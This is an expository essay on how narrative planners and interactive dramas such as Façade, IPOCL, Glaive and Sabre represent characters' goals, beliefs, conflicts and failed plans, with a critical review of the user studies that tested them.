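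The game designer Richard Evans disagreed in a comment on *EP 8.6*, another instalment of Wardrip-Fruin's book (2008). He argued that independent characters working within a script would produce new variations by themselves, and that Façade had needed so much writing for so little drama because it lacked them. Stern disputed this explanation, but wrote that he would like a better balance between joint and independent behaviour in future projects. The disagreement seems to me to be largely about authoring effort, and it does not settle where a character's motives should be kept.

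### What Grace wants

Someone who read all the ABL code could predict Grace's behaviour in detail, including which remarks will interrupt her, what she'll try if her first attempt fails, what she'll drop for something more pressing, and when she needs Trip's cooperation. They could also see how her tone changes with the affinity score, which represents whose side the couple think the player is on.

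Nothing in the architecture that Mateas and Stern describe represents whether Grace wants to stay married. Whether the couple split up depends on the final scores of the social games, and Grace's program never compares leaving with staying. Her reasons for disliking the apartment are in the dialogue and the backstory, where a human listener can understand them, but the program just plays the recorded lines.

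The feelings of Façade's characters have little to do with their goals. Hap had an emotion model called Em, which produced emotions when a character's goals succeeded or failed, and these emotions could affect the character's behaviour. Mateas regretted that ABL did not include Em. Façade has a simpler mood system, so an interrupted goal doesn't by itself make Trip frustrated.

Dennett could still reply that a player who treats Grace as wanting an ally will predict her fairly well, at least during an argument. This is fair, but the pattern depends on the beat as much as on Grace. When the beat ends, the program removes the behaviours that produced it and gives her others. Her resentment seems steady because two writers kept her in character across 27 separate beats.

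### When the program misunderstands

Façade reduces everything the player types to one of roughly 30 *discourse acts*, such as agreeing, flirting, criticising or referring to a topic. "Grace isn't telling the truth" becomes a criticism of Grace. The rules look for telltale fragments of text and tend to accept too much. Mateas and Stern estimate that this process fails about 30% of the time. They also judge that players get the full, immediate and specific response they wanted only about a quarter of the time, and little or no response about a tenth of the time.

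Grace and Trip are self-absorbed by design, so that when the program can't parse a remark, they can plausibly ignore it and carry on. This helps to hide the failure, because the player can put their rudeness down to vanity, which is correct within the fiction.

Mehta, Dow and colleagues, in *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama*, looked at how often this cover works. They had twelve people each play three versions of Façade, then showed them video of the strange moments, asked how they had interpreted them, and compared the answers with the program's logs. Players often found a reading that fitted a misunderstanding into the story, so the conversation didn't seem to break down even though the program had failed. It hurt the experience, though, when a character repeated back what the program had only half understood. In one exchange a player suggested that the couple should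 talk in private, and Grace objected to being called uncommunicative. A vague "uh huh, anyway" would have been safer. Twelve players are too few to show how common it is for players to explain away such failures, but the study does show that a player's satisfaction is poor evidence that the program understood what they said.

People have long credited programs with more understanding than they have. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, which imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Some users thought it came close to understanding language, a mistake computer scientists came to call the *Eliza effect*. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, observes that free conversation soon destroys the illusion. For example, if you tell Eliza that it is going to repeat your words as a question, it does so.

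Restricting the conversation protects the illusion of understanding. Wardrip-Fruin cites an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people described their problems to someone they took to be a counsellor, received random yes or no answers, and found them thoughtful. A slightly wider range of random replies would soon have shown that they were random. Anyone who infers an agent's goals from a narrow set of permitted responses could be misled in the same way.

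Façade lets players type whatever they like. One player sat on the couch, answered the phone and otherwise behaved normally, but said nothing except "Brains". Wardrip-Fruin notes that the drama mostly went on working through its beat goals without any intelligible contribution from the player. This shows that much of the couple's apparent interest in their guest comes from the scheduling of beat goals.

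A surface can also make a program look simpler than it is. Wardrip-Fruin named this the *Tale-Spin effect*, after the 1976 story generator. *Three Play Effects* describes a story in which hungry Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George believes that Arthur trusts him. He works out four consequences of Arthur's believing a false answer, then the consequences of each of those. None would leave him better or worse off, so he falls back on his basic personality and decides to lie. The story's text includes none of this reasoning. In a similar story that *EP 5.4* quotes (Wardrip-Fruin 2008), the reader learns only that a bird was inclined to lie, and the decision might as well have been random. Players could not discover that it was reasoned, because Tale-Spin let them do little more than choose from menus.

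Façade has some of this trouble too. Its voice acting makes Grace and Trip far more engaging than printed text would, but many internal states have to share a limited stock of recordings. Mateas and Stern also chose not to display the scores of the social games, because on-screen meters would have spoiled the theatre, and they admit that players often couldn't tell how those games stood. Players had the most trouble with the game that tracks what Grace and Trip have learned about themselves. A player can therefore miss the moment when Grace comes to understand her part in the failure of her marriage, even though the program represents it. The same player can be quite sure that she wants to save the marriage, a goal the program doesn't represent.

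## Intention as commitment, and what happens when plans fail or collide

Façade can play through to its ending without any record of whether Grace wants to stay married. Riedl and Young's 2010 planner, IPOCL (Intent-Driven Partial Order Causal Link), doesn't allow such gaps. It has to find a goal for every voluntary action and something that gave the character that goal.

### How IPOCL finds a reason

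For each action in IPOCL, an author states the precondition and effect, as for any planner, and also names the *actors*, the characters who must intend it. Slaying a monster has one actor. Marrying has two, so the bride and the groom each need a reason, though not necessarily the same one. The author can also mark an action as a *happening*, which may occur without anyone intending it, such as an accident or an involuntary reaction. In Riedl and Young's stories, falling in love is a happening, but slaying a monster must be intentional.

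Some actions have an effect of the form intends(*a*, *g*). When a scary monster appears in front of Aladdin, for instance, the effect is intends(Aladdin, the monster is dead). This means only that it is now reasonable for Aladdin to have that goal. If he doesn't act on it, the goal is left out of the story. Riedl and Young allow intends among the effects of an action but never among its preconditions. If marrying required the groom to intend to be married to the bride, no character could marry someone as revenge on a third person.

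A goal and the actions that serve it make up a *frame of commitment*. The clearest definition comes from Haslum, in *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*. A set of actions is a frame for character *a* and goal *g* if it meets four conditions:

1. *a* is an actor of every action in the set.
2. The final action in the set makes *g* true.
3. A *motivating step*, which comes before the whole set, has the effect intends(*a*, *g*).
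4. Every other action in the set leads to the final one through a chain of causal links, or by giving someone else a goal that helps.

Riedl and Young's fourth condition, as they word it, requires only that the other actions come before the final one. Haslum points out that this would let any unrelated action into the frame, although Riedl and Young's program applies the stricter rule.

To see how the planner builds frames, suppose the author asks for a story in which the President of the United States becomes corrupt. In Riedl and Young's example, the search goes like this:

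1. The planner adds an action in which a villain bribes the President. The bribe has four effects: the President is corrupt, the villain controls him, the President has the money, and the villain no longer has it. Any of them could be the villain's reason. The planner picks control and opens a frame for it.
2. The new frame has a flaw, because nothing has given the villain this goal. The planner repairs it from the initial state, where the author has already written that the villain wants control of the President.
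3. The villain needs money for the bribe, so the planner has a hero give it to him. It decides that the hero's goal is for the villain to have the money, which creates another flaw of the same kind. It repairs this one by having the villain coerce the hero.
4. The coercion now needs a reason too. The planner notices that it leads to the money and that the money makes the bribe possible, so it adds the coercion to the villain's existing frame.

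Until the fourth step, the coercion is an *orphan*, an action that belongs to no frame. A finished plan may contain no orphans except happenings. If the planner has repaired everything else and an orphan remains, it has to go back and try a different plan.

IPOCL also applies Bratman's rule against contradictory intentions. If a character has two frames with directly opposed goals, the planner makes the character finish one before starting the other. The planner does little to prevent less direct conflicts between goals.

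### Who wants what in the Aladdin story

For their main test, Riedl and Young used a storyworld loosely based on *Aladdin*. King Jafar, the beautiful Jasmine and a loyal knight called Aladdin are in a castle. In the mountains, a dragon has a magic lamp with a genie inside. The author goal is for Jafar to be married to Jasmine and for the genie to be dead, and at the start no character intends either. IPOCL's solution contains five frames:

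| Character and goal | Since which event | Actions that serve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Jafar wants to be married to Jasmine | He sees her and falls in love (a happening) | He orders Aladdin to fetch the lamp, summons the genie, commands it to make Jasmine love him, and marries her |
| Aladdin wants Jafar to have the lamp | Jafar's order | He travels to the mountains, slays the dragon, takes the lamp, travels back and hands it over |
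| The genie wants Jasmine to love Jafar | Jafar's command | It casts a spell on her |
| Jasmine wants to be married to Jafar | The genie's spell | She marries him |
| Aladdin wants the genie dead | The genie looks threatening (a happening) | He slays it |

IPOCL records where a goal came from, but it treats a goal that a character formed the same as one that another character put there. For example, Jasmine's wish to marry, which a spell produced, counts as much as Jafar's.

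Finding this story took 12.3 hours, about 11.6 of which the computer spent reclaiming memory. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible motives. The wedding has six effects, and for each spouse the planner may choose one of them or none as a goal. This gives 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, and since the wedding can take place in the castle or in the mountains, the first decision has 98 options.

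Haslum showed that an ordinary planner can do the same job much faster if a program first rewrites the problem. The program splits each action into several versions, one for every pairing of an effect with a goal the actor might have. "Slay the dragon" becomes "slay the dragon to have it dead", "slay the dragon as a step towards Jafar's having the lamp", and so on. Each version has the relevant goal as a precondition. If an action doesn't achieve the goal itself, the plan counts as a solution only if the same character later uses the action's effect in another action for the same goal.

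The translation shows that IPOCL's notion of intention is minimal, since a planner with no concept of a character can meet all its requirements for motivated characters by tracking preconditions and effects.

### Whether readers see the intentions

Riedl and Young gave the same Aladdin problem to IPOCL and to a conventional planner, then turned both plans into simple English. The conventional planner's story lacks Jafar's order to Aladdin, his command to the genie, and the genie's threatening appearance. Aladdin fetches the lamp unasked, and the story gives no reason for the genie's spell or for Aladdin killing the genie.

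Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the two stories, then rated possible answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). For example, one possible answer to why Aladdin slew the dragon was that Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. Riedl and Young had already sorted the answers into good and poor using QUEST, a psychological model that uses a diagram of a story's events and goals to predict which answers people will accept. If a story makes its characters' reasons clear, readers should rate QUEST's good answers high and its poor answers low.

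| | IPOCL story | Conventional story | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of good answers | 3.20 | 2.99 | p just under 0.06 |
| Mean rating of poor answers | 1.19 | 1.30 | p below 0.05 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and the first is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The IPOCL story was also longer, and its text stated some intentions outright, including that "Aladdin wants King Jafar to have the magic lamp", so a reader could answer some of the questions by finding the right sentence. Riedl and Young doubted that either confound made a difference, since people readily infer intentions from stories, but the experiment can't rule out an effect. The two groups also rated different sets of questions, 82 for the IPOCL story and 52 for the other.

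The most useful finding came from readers of the conventional story, who rated the supposedly good answers fairly high on average but varied far more in their ratings than the other group. When Riedl and Young investigated the variation, they found that people tend to accept a motive if nothing in the story contradicts it. They suggest that readers keep several explanations of a character's behaviour in mind until the story rules some of them out. This helps storytellers, because the audience will fill in many missing motives unprompted. It may also explain why players of Façade can be sure of a goal that the program doesn't represent.

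### Plans that fail

The main objection to IPOCL is that no character can start a plan and fail to finish it, because a frame of commitment has to end with an action that achieves its goal. If a hero opposes a villain, the planner can only let the villain achieve his goal and then let the hero achieve the opposite one. Riedl and Young acknowledged this limitation and traced it to the backward search, which adds an action only when something later needs it.

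The restriction rules out many stories, including most comedy and tragedy. It also misrepresents intention, because people often intend things they never manage to do.

*A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level* (Ware, Young and colleagues, 2014) removed it with a planner called CPOCL. ("Fabula" is literary theory's term for the events of a story, as distinct from how they are told.) CPOCL marks each step of a plan as executed or unexecuted. An unexecuted step is one that a character intended to take but never took. It can't create the conditions that executed steps need, but it can explain why a character took them. If a man buys a ring and his fiancée leaves him before the wedding, the wedding is an unexecuted step that still explains why he bought the ring.

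CPOCL is stricter than IPOCL in requiring every character who acquires a goal to have a plan for it, even if the plan fails. In IPOCL, a character can ignore a goal that an event has given it.

*Glaive* (Ware and Young, 2014) got the same result from a forward search, which starts at the initial state and tries actions one after another. Its example is a simplified *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Indiana Jones knows where the Ark of the Covenant is buried and wants the US Army to have it. The Nazis want to open it, which will kill them. The story's author wants the army to have the Ark and the Nazis to be dead.

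In Glaive's solution, Jones digs up the Ark, the Nazis take it from him at gunpoint, they open it and die, and the army takes it from their bodies. Jones's digging is a problem for IPOCL because he never gets to hand over the Ark. But Glaive has also explored a branch in which he digs it up and gives it to the army. The Nazis survive in that branch, so it can't be the story, but it shows that Jones had a workable plan that began with digging, and Glaive counts that plan as his reason to dig. Once Glaive has found a character's plan in one branch, it treats the opening steps of that plan as motivated in every other branch where they occur.

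So an action makes sense as long as some plan containing it exists, even if that plan doesn't succeed. This is much closer to the ordinary idea of intention. It also makes intentions harder to infer from events alone, because the evidence for what Jones intended is in a version of events that never happened. Glaive can find that version in its own search.

Glaive is also far faster. It solved the Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds after visiting 12 states, where IPOCL had visited 673,079 partial plans. Part of the gain comes from ignoring any action that couldn't serve a goal its actor currently has. Glaive solved six of eight test problems in all, but needed 28 seconds for one about the theft of medicine in the Wild West. (Researchers have since given both the Aladdin and the Western problems to language models.)

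In all these failures, something in the world blocks a sound plan. *HeadSpace*, by Sanghrajka, Young and Thorne, adds plans that fail because the character is mistaken about the world.

### Conflict as a threatened link

Once a planner can represent failed plans, it can also represent conflict. Ware and colleagues took their definition from literary theorists, for whom conflict occurs when something thwarts a character's plan, or would have thwarted it had it succeeded. In planning terms, a conflict has these parts:

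- One character's plan contains a causal link, in which step *s* makes a condition *p* true and step *t* needs *p*.
- Another plan contains a step *u* that makes *p* false and could occur between *s* and *t*.
- At least one of *t* and *u* is unexecuted.

Ordinary planners remove every such threat. CPOCL deliberately keeps some of them.

In the Western story, a snake bites a boy called Timmy. His father, Hank, goes to the general store and steals medicine from Carl, the shopkeeper. Hank intends to ride home and heal Timmy. The theft gives William, the sheriff, the goal of killing Hank, so he goes to the store and shoots him. Carl then takes his medicine back.

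To heal Timmy, Hank must be alive and have the medicine. He steals the medicine, but Carl takes it from him and William kills him. The ride home and the healing remain in the finished plan as unexecuted steps, and without them the theft would have no motive.

Carl's and William's plans conflict with Hank's over something each side needs to be true, though neither man has anything against Timmy. Such a conflict doesn't require one character to want what another wants to avoid. Ware and colleagues contrast this with an older story generator that treated hero and villain as opponents in a zero-sum game. They thought that approach oversimplified the villain, who should stand in the hero's way only when the villain's own goals require it.

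Both plans in a conflict may belong to the same character. In another version of the Western, Hank escapes the sheriff, but then a snake bites him too. He has only enough medicine for one person, so his plan to heal himself threatens his plan to heal his son. A character's plan can also conflict with an accident or natural disaster. CPOCL attributes these events to a special character called Fate, so the same definition covers a conflict between a rancher and a snake.

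Ware and colleagues also proposed ways to measure a conflict. *Balance*, for example, compares how likely each side is to succeed, regardless of the outcome. It favours Hank when William sets out, because only interference can stop Hank, while William has just an even chance in a shootout. *Stakes* measures the difference between what a character would gain by winning and what they would lose by losing. An author can ask CPOCL for a story with, say, the highest possible stakes.

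In a test of the definition, 27 people read up to three short stories each and reported a total of 486 conflicts. CPOCL found every conflict that enough readers agreed on, but it also found many that few readers had reported. Some of these arise because planners describe actions in more detail than readers think about. At one point, William intends to take the medicine from Hank *at the general store*, so Hank's leaving the store counts as a conflict, even though William could take the medicine from him somewhere else.

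In a second study, 30 people ranked four stories on each of four measures. CPOCL's predicted order was the most popular for balance, for how close the opponents were, and for how much better or worse off the conflict left a character. For stakes, it was the fifth most popular of the 24 possible orders.

These results support only the definition itself. In the first study, the screen displayed what every character was planning at each moment, and the instructions explained what to count as a conflict. Participants therefore didn't have to work out the plans, and people who know two plans can usually tell whether they collide.

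### A goblin, a bandit and a guard

In The Best Laid Plans, a computer game built on the narrative planner Glaive, the player controls a goblin whose master, the Dark Overlord, has sent it to a village for a bottle of hair tonic. The player first acts out a complete plan for fetching the tonic. The game then replays the plan, but the other characters may now act too. Glaive's author goal is for the goblin to die, and Glaive may use only actions that the other characters have reasons to take. If Glaive succeeds, time rewinds to just before the goblin's death and the player has to think of something else.

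In one playthrough, the goblin buys the tonic and sets off home, but a bandit who wants the tonic kills the goblin. On the second attempt, the goblin goes back to town and steals a sword to fight with. The bandit follows it there. The town guard, who wants criminals dead, kills the bandit and then the goblin, because stealing the sword made it a criminal too.

In *Intentionality and Conflict in The Best Laid Plans Interactive Narrative Virtual Environment*, Ware and Young (2016) had 75 people play the game and kept the results of 64. Of these, 21 played a version in which the other characters only responded to the goblin, for instance by trading with it. Another 21 played the Glaive version, and 22 played a version in which the characters followed rules a researcher had written by hand. Afterwards, the players rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale.

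| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| "The other characters were following their own goals" | Significantly more agreement in the Glaive and scripted versions than in the passive one |
| "The other characters were reacting to the things I did" | The same |
| "Some characters were trying to prevent me from accomplishing my goals" | The same |
| "The other characters had good reasons for their actions" | Most players agreed in all three versions |
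| "Some characters were trying to help me accomplish my goals" | No significant difference, as expected, because the game has no friendly characters |

Glaive and the handwritten rules did not differ significantly on any of the statements. With about 20 players in each group, this doesn't prove the two are equally good, but it is encouraging for a program that needs no rules written for each situation.

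The comparison with the passive version is weaker evidence. Players who saw other characters pursue the goblin recognised that those characters had goals, and players who saw characters stand around mostly didn't. This doesn't show that players can tell a motivated attack from an unmotivated one. Ware and Young considered adding a version in which everyone attacks the goblin for no reason, which would have tested this, but decided against it because they feared that few people would put up with it to the end. The game also gave players some help in recognising goals, since the Dark Overlord warns the goblin about the bandit's intentions and merchants make sales pitches.

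The result for "good reasons" is odd, because the characters in the passive version did almost nothing. Ware and Young suspect that players didn't know how to answer. The result also fits what Riedl and Young found with the Aladdin stories, where readers accepted motives as long as nothing contradicted them.

The guard caused trouble during development. Besides wanting criminals dead, he wanted something to eat, and he had no money. Ware and Young expected players to exploit his hunger, perhaps by giving him poisoned food. Instead, at the start of every game, he walked to the tavern, stole some food, ate it, and then killed himself because he was now a criminal. The planner's definitions allowed this because each action served one of his goals and the theft put him in conflict with himself. Ware and Young solved the problem by banning him from the tavern. They suggest ranking a character's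 goals instead, as the designers of the medicine game later did, so that a guard who cares more about justice than about food would go hungry rather than steal.

### When a character drops a goal

IPOCL specifies how a character acquires a goal but has no explicit way for the character to give it up. In CPOCL, a plan at least has a defined end, when something thwarts it or, if nothing does, after its last executed step. Unlike Hank, who is dead, a character who survives a failed plan has to decide whether to try another way or drop the goal.

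*The Case for Intention Revision in Stories and its Incorporation into IRIS* (Fendt and Young, 2011) argues that story generators should model this decision. Its system, IRIS (Intention Revision in Storytelling), gives the protagonist beliefs, desires and intentions that change during the story. *Leveraging Intention Revision in Narrative Planning to Create Suspenseful Stories* (Fendt, 2014) builds on Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent may drop a goal only when it believes the goal has come about or never will. The rule doesn't cover what should happen to the rest of the agent's plans, so Fendt also uses van der Hoek's logical account of intention revision, in which new information should disturb an agent's state of mind as little as possible.

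In van der Hoek's example, an agent wants a nice breakfast tomorrow, which requires milk, cereal and good coffee. It also wants to be energetic, which requires good coffee. For both reasons, it intends to have an espresso. When it learns that there will be no milk, it should drop the nice breakfast but keep the espresso, which still serves the goal of being energetic. Someone who saw the agent make coffee the next morning couldn't tell that it had dropped a goal.

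IRIS uses revision to create suspense. After the protagonist makes a plan, the program inserts an action by another character that will make the plan fail. The audience sees this action but the protagonist doesn't, so the protagonist carries on for a while with a plan the audience knows will fail. On discovering the problem, the protagonist changes the plan or the intention behind it. A change in the protagonist's beliefs triggers this revision, and it may come long after the change in the world.

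Fendt's experiments used short texts and a text adventure game to measure how much suspense people felt, so they don't show whether an audience can tell a character who has given up a goal from one who is looking for another way to reach it. IRIS also gives this full treatment only to the protagonist. The program can use the other characters to carry out any threat it inserts.

### Motives supplied after the fact

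IPOCL's deepest problem, already seen with the knight who kills the king, is that the planner often chooses an action first and the motive afterwards. A record of the search for the Aladdin story shows the order. The author wanted the genie dead, so the planner had Aladdin slay it. The planner then made the genie's death Aladdin's goal and looked for an event that could have given him that goal. It had the genie frighten him by looking threatening. This was the last of the story's 13 events to enter the plan, although in the finished story it appears to be the reason Aladdin kills the genie.

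One could reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. Novelists also decide that someone must die and work out the murderer's motive later, and readers judge the finished book. The planner also can't make up just any motive. For example, it couldn't have Jafar order the killing, because the genie's death wouldn't help him get married.

But the planner's own rules were only partly responsible for keeping the motives sensible. Riedl and Young also gave it a list of goals they considered reasonable for each character, with a penalty of 5,000 points for any goal not on the list, compared with one point for an extra action. Jafar wanting Jasmine dead, for instance, wasn't on the list. Without this kind of guidance, the planner ran out of memory before finding a story. Fendt adds that IPOCL can give a character an intention that conflicts with the character's behavior in the rest of the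 story.

Glaive deals with much of this. Because it searches forwards, it considers an action only if the actor already has a goal that the action might serve, so the motive comes first in the search as well as in the story. The guard in The Best Laid Plans is the best evidence that these goals do more than justify the author's choices. The author goal did not require his death, which spoiled the game for the people who had written his goals. The game's preference for stories in which other characters achieve many goals may have encouraged his death, but it would hardly have surprised the game's writers if they had invented his motive to excuse an event they had planned.

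Even so, the author goal still helps to decide which of a character's reasonable actions occur, as it did in the medicine game.

A motive is more convincing when it explains more actions. Aladdin's wish to bring Jafar the lamp explains five actions in two places, including a fight with a dragon, and an observer who knew of the wish would have expected most of them. His wish for the genie's death explains only one action, and what he wishes for is just that action's effect. Riedl and Young suggest that a planner might prefer stories with fewer goals and longer sequences of actions for each. The same preference would be useful to someone auditing an AI agent, since anyone can explain a single action by saying that the agent wanted its result.

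## Why a goal explains an action only together with a belief

A motive can account for a long series of actions and still be wrong if it rests on a mistake about what the character believed. In one short Western, Sheriff William loads money into a wagon and tells a gunman, Jack, about it. William then takes the money out and hides in the wagon himself. Jack holds up the wagon because he wants the money and believes it is still there, and William arrests him. Someone who assumed that Jack knew what was in the wagon would have to conclude that he wanted to be caught.

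IPOCL and Glaive could not have produced this story, because their characters know everything that is true in the storyworld. *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning* (Shirvani, Ware and Farrell, 2017), which the story comes from, showed how a planner can represent a character with mistaken beliefs. In a story graph, actions connect states. The paper added a second kind of link, from each state to the state that a particular character believes is real. Jack's link leads to a state in which the money is in the wagon. To find out what the sheriff believes that Jack believes, the program follows the sheriff's link and then Jack's link from the state it reaches. It can continue like this to any depth. Representing what one agent believes about another's beliefs and goals is generally called *theory of mind*.

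Shirvani and colleagues' main example is a version of *Treasure Island*. Jim Hawkins has a map but needs Long John Silver to take him to the island, and Silver believes there is no treasure. Hawkins spreads a rumour that there is. Silver now has a reason to sail, because he expects Hawkins to dig up the treasure and intends to take it from him. Silver's plan includes an action that only Hawkins will perform, which Glaive would not allow. Shirvani and colleagues call this *anticipation*, and permit it whenever the planning character can see why the other one would act.

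They also tested whether readers keep track of beliefs in this way. People read the Western or one of two other stories and answered questions such as what William believes Jack believes. The model matched the readers' answers to 95% of 62 questions. A model with one level of belief, plus a single set of beliefs that everyone attributes to everyone else, matched 54%, and a model with all-knowing characters matched 40%. The stories favoured the nested model, since the researchers had chosen them to depend on nested beliefs. Many people also found the task hard. Of 255 responses, 195 contained a mistake about the starting situation or the plot, and many readers confused what the sheriff believed with what Jack believed the sheriff believed. The model therefore describes well how careful readers reason, but probably not how everyone does.

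### What Sabre knows about its characters

In *Sabre* (2021), Ware and Siler turned this model into a working planner. Their running example is the medicine game, in which the player is Tom. He starts at his grandmother's cottage with one coin. The merchant, at the market, sells medicine and a sword for one coin each. The guard, also at the market, has a sword and wants to punish criminals. The bandit, in a nearby camp, has a sword and a coin and wants more valuables. A crossroads connects the cottage, the market and the camp.

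Sabre represents goals with *utility functions*, which assign each state a number for how good it is for a character or for the author. Each function is a list of cases, and the first case that applies supplies the number.

| Whose utility | Rule |
|---|---|
| The author's | 2 if Tom is at the cottage with the medicine; otherwise 1 if Tom is dead; otherwise 0 |
| The merchant's | 0 if she is a criminal; otherwise the number of coins she has |

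The author would prefer that Tom succeed but will accept his death. The merchant wants money but won't commit a crime to get it.

Every action has a precondition, an effect, a set of *consenting characters* (the equivalent of IPOCL's actors), and a rule for who observes it. An attack needs only the attacker's consent, while a sale needs the buyer's and the seller's. Everyone in the same place observes an attack. Characters who observe an action update their beliefs with its effects, and the others keep their old beliefs. If the bandit kills Tom at the crossroads, the guard at the market still thinks Tom is alive.

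Some changes happen automatically, through rules called *triggers*. For example, a character who arrives somewhere sees who else is there. A character can also observe something it thought impossible. If the guard believes the bandit is dead and then sees her attack Tom, he first corrects his belief that she is dead, since a dead bandit couldn't attack. He then updates his beliefs with the result of the attack, that Tom is dead.

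Even one attack produces infinitely many beliefs. The bandit knows that Tom is dead and that any witness knows it, the witness knows that the bandit knows, and so on. Sabre determines in advance which of these beliefs some rule in the storyworld could ever check, and calculates only those.

### The definition of an explained action

Let β(*c*, *s*) be the state that character *c* believes in when the real state is *s*. Let α(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, *s*) be the state that results from taking the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in order, starting from *s*, and letting any triggers fire. It is undefined if one of the actions is impossible when its turn comes. Let u(*c*, *s*) be the utility of *s* for *c*. An action *a*₁ is *explained* for *c* in *s* when it meets five conditions:

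| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with *n* ≥ 1 | Some plan starts with this action |
| 2 | α(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, β(*c*, *s*)) is defined | The character believes the whole plan is possible |
| 3 | u(*c*, α(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, β(*c*, *s*))) > u(*c*, β(*c*, *s*)) | The character believes the plan will leave it better off |
| 4 | For every *i* > 1, *a*ᵢ is explained in α(*a*₁…*a*ᵢ₋₁, β(*c*, *s*)) | Each later action makes sense for everyone who must consent to it |
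| 5 | No strict subsequence of *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ meets all five conditions with the same or higher utility | The plan has no unnecessary steps |

An action is explained outright when it is explained for all its consenting characters.

A *solution* is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that meets four conditions, where *s*₀ is the real initial state:

1. α(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, *s*₀) is defined, so the events can really happen.
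2. u(author, α(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, *s*₀)) > u(author, *s*₀), so the story leaves the author better off.
3. Every action is explained in the state just before it.
4. No strict subsequence meets the first three conditions.

The real state of the story world determines whether the story's events can happen and whether the author's goal is met. A character's reasons for acting depend only on what it believes that state to be, so it can follow a plan that cannot succeed, as long as its next step is actually possible.

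### Why the merchant sells but doesn't give

In this example, Tom's utility is 1 when he is at the cottage with the medicine and 0 otherwise. Walking to the market leaves it at 0, so the walk makes sense only as part of a longer plan. Tom plans to walk to the market, buy the medicine and walk home, which would raise his utility to 1. He believes the plan is possible because he knows where the merchant is and what she sells. The sale needs her consent, and Tom believes she would gain a coin from it. All five conditions hold. If Tom planned to walk to the market, home and back again before buying, the fifth condition would fail, because he could skip the first two walks and still reach a utility of 1.

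The merchant mistakenly believes at first that Tom has no money, so she has no reason to take the medicine to his cottage. When he arrives at the market, a trigger shows her the coin. Selling him the medicine will now make her one coin richer, so she consents.

Giving Tom the medicine would not by itself make her richer. She could give it to him and then sell him the sword for his coin, which would leave her one coin better off, as the third condition requires. But she would earn the same coin by selling the sword and keeping the medicine, so the gift is an unnecessary step. Tom therefore can't count on a gift when he makes his own plan.

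Beliefs matter just as much for the other two. If the bandit doesn't see Tom leave, she still believes he is at the cottage with a coin, so walking there to rob him is an explained action. Someone who knew only where Tom really was might think she wanted to see his grandmother. The guard wants to punish criminals. Suppose the bandit has committed no crime until she robs Tom. If she robs him at the market, the guard sees it and has a reason to attack her. If she does it at the crossroads, she is just as much a criminal, but the guard has no reason to attack her because he doesn't know about the robbery.

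### What the combination adds and costs

To test whether a planner needs both motives and beliefs, Ware and Siler turned each off in turn. Characters with intention alone try to raise their utility but know everything, while those with belief alone need no motive but do only what they think is possible. For each test problem, a program listed every plan up to the length of Sabre's shortest solution and counted how many each version of the planner accepted. The figures for the medicine game are averages over two versions of the game.

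| Problem | Full Sabre | Intention alone | Belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | 3 plans | None | 110, none valid for Sabre |
| A fable adapted from TALE-SPIN | 6 | None | 110, none valid for Sabre |
| A pirate story | 2 | None | 4, of which 2 valid for Sabre |
| The medicine game | 1 | None | 14, of which 1 valid for Sabre |
| Space, a problem written for Glaive | 2 | 2, of which 1 valid for Sabre | 1, valid for Sabre |

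Generating stories with all-knowing characters and discarding those that got the beliefs wrong would not work for the Raiders problem, because there would be no stories to choose from. The 110 plans from belief alone resemble the two-step castle story, in which every step is possible but no character has a reason to take it. Sabre's three plans are not among the 110, presumably because some of their steps serve only to explain the characters' behaviour and become redundant once motives don't matter.

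Ware and Siler warn that these counts don't prove that Sabre is better than planners built for other problems. Glaive had solved an earlier version of Raiders, in which an ordinary fact recorded who knew where the Ark was. Ware and Siler replaced that fact with real beliefs, so the count of zero for intention alone comes from the rewritten problem.

Planning with both goals and beliefs adds search time. Whenever Sabre considers an action, it has to look for a plan for each consenting character, starting from what that character believes the state of the world to be. If that plan needs someone else's consent, another search begins inside the first. The pirate story took about a millisecond and Raiders 1.4 seconds, but the medicine game, the largest problem, took 6.2 hours on average, even though it has only four characters.

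Wellnitz and Martens report in *Towards Managing Epistemic Complexity in Narrative Games* that games relying on what characters believe are especially hard to write and debug, and that bugs get into the released versions.

### Do audiences want both?

In 2018, Shirvani, Farrell and Ware, in *Combining Intentionality and Belief*, asked people to judge plans directly. In their storyworld, Blackbeard has buried treasure on Skull Island. Marley has a ship, James has a map, and both want the treasure. In one version, Blackbeard digs it up and takes it to Port Royal without Marley's knowledge. Four of the plans she might then consider are:

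| Marley's plan | Does every step serve a goal? | Does she believe it is possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sail to Skull Island with James, let him dig up the treasure, steal it from him | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but also steal his map after he has dug up the treasure | No | Yes |
| Sail to Port Royal and steal the treasure from Blackbeard | Yes | No |
| Steal James's map, then sail to Port Royal and steal the treasure from Blackbeard | No | No |

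The first plan is bound to fail and the third would work, but only the first makes sense for Marley.

A program generated every sequence of up to seven actions that ended with Marley having the treasure, and split each into a story so far and a plan for the rest. Each participant saw two randomly chosen plans that continued the same story and chose the one that made more sense, given Marley's goals and beliefs. Each comparison received 60 usable answers.

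| Preference | p-value |
|---|---|
| Plans with both motive and belief over all others | 0.011 |
| Plans that fit her beliefs over those that don't | 0.024 |
| Plans with good motives over those without | 0.059 |
| Plans with good motives over plans with neither | 0.046 |
| Plans with both over plans with exactly one | 0.085 |

Plans with only good motives, or only a fit with Marley's beliefs, did not do significantly better than plans with neither. This is the most direct evidence that a goal explains little without the right belief, but it is modest. With 60 answers, even the strongest result would mean only about two in three people chose the predicted plan, and the study could easily have missed a real but smaller advantage for motive alone. Participants were also told to consider goals and beliefs, and were promised a bonus for the "correct" choice.

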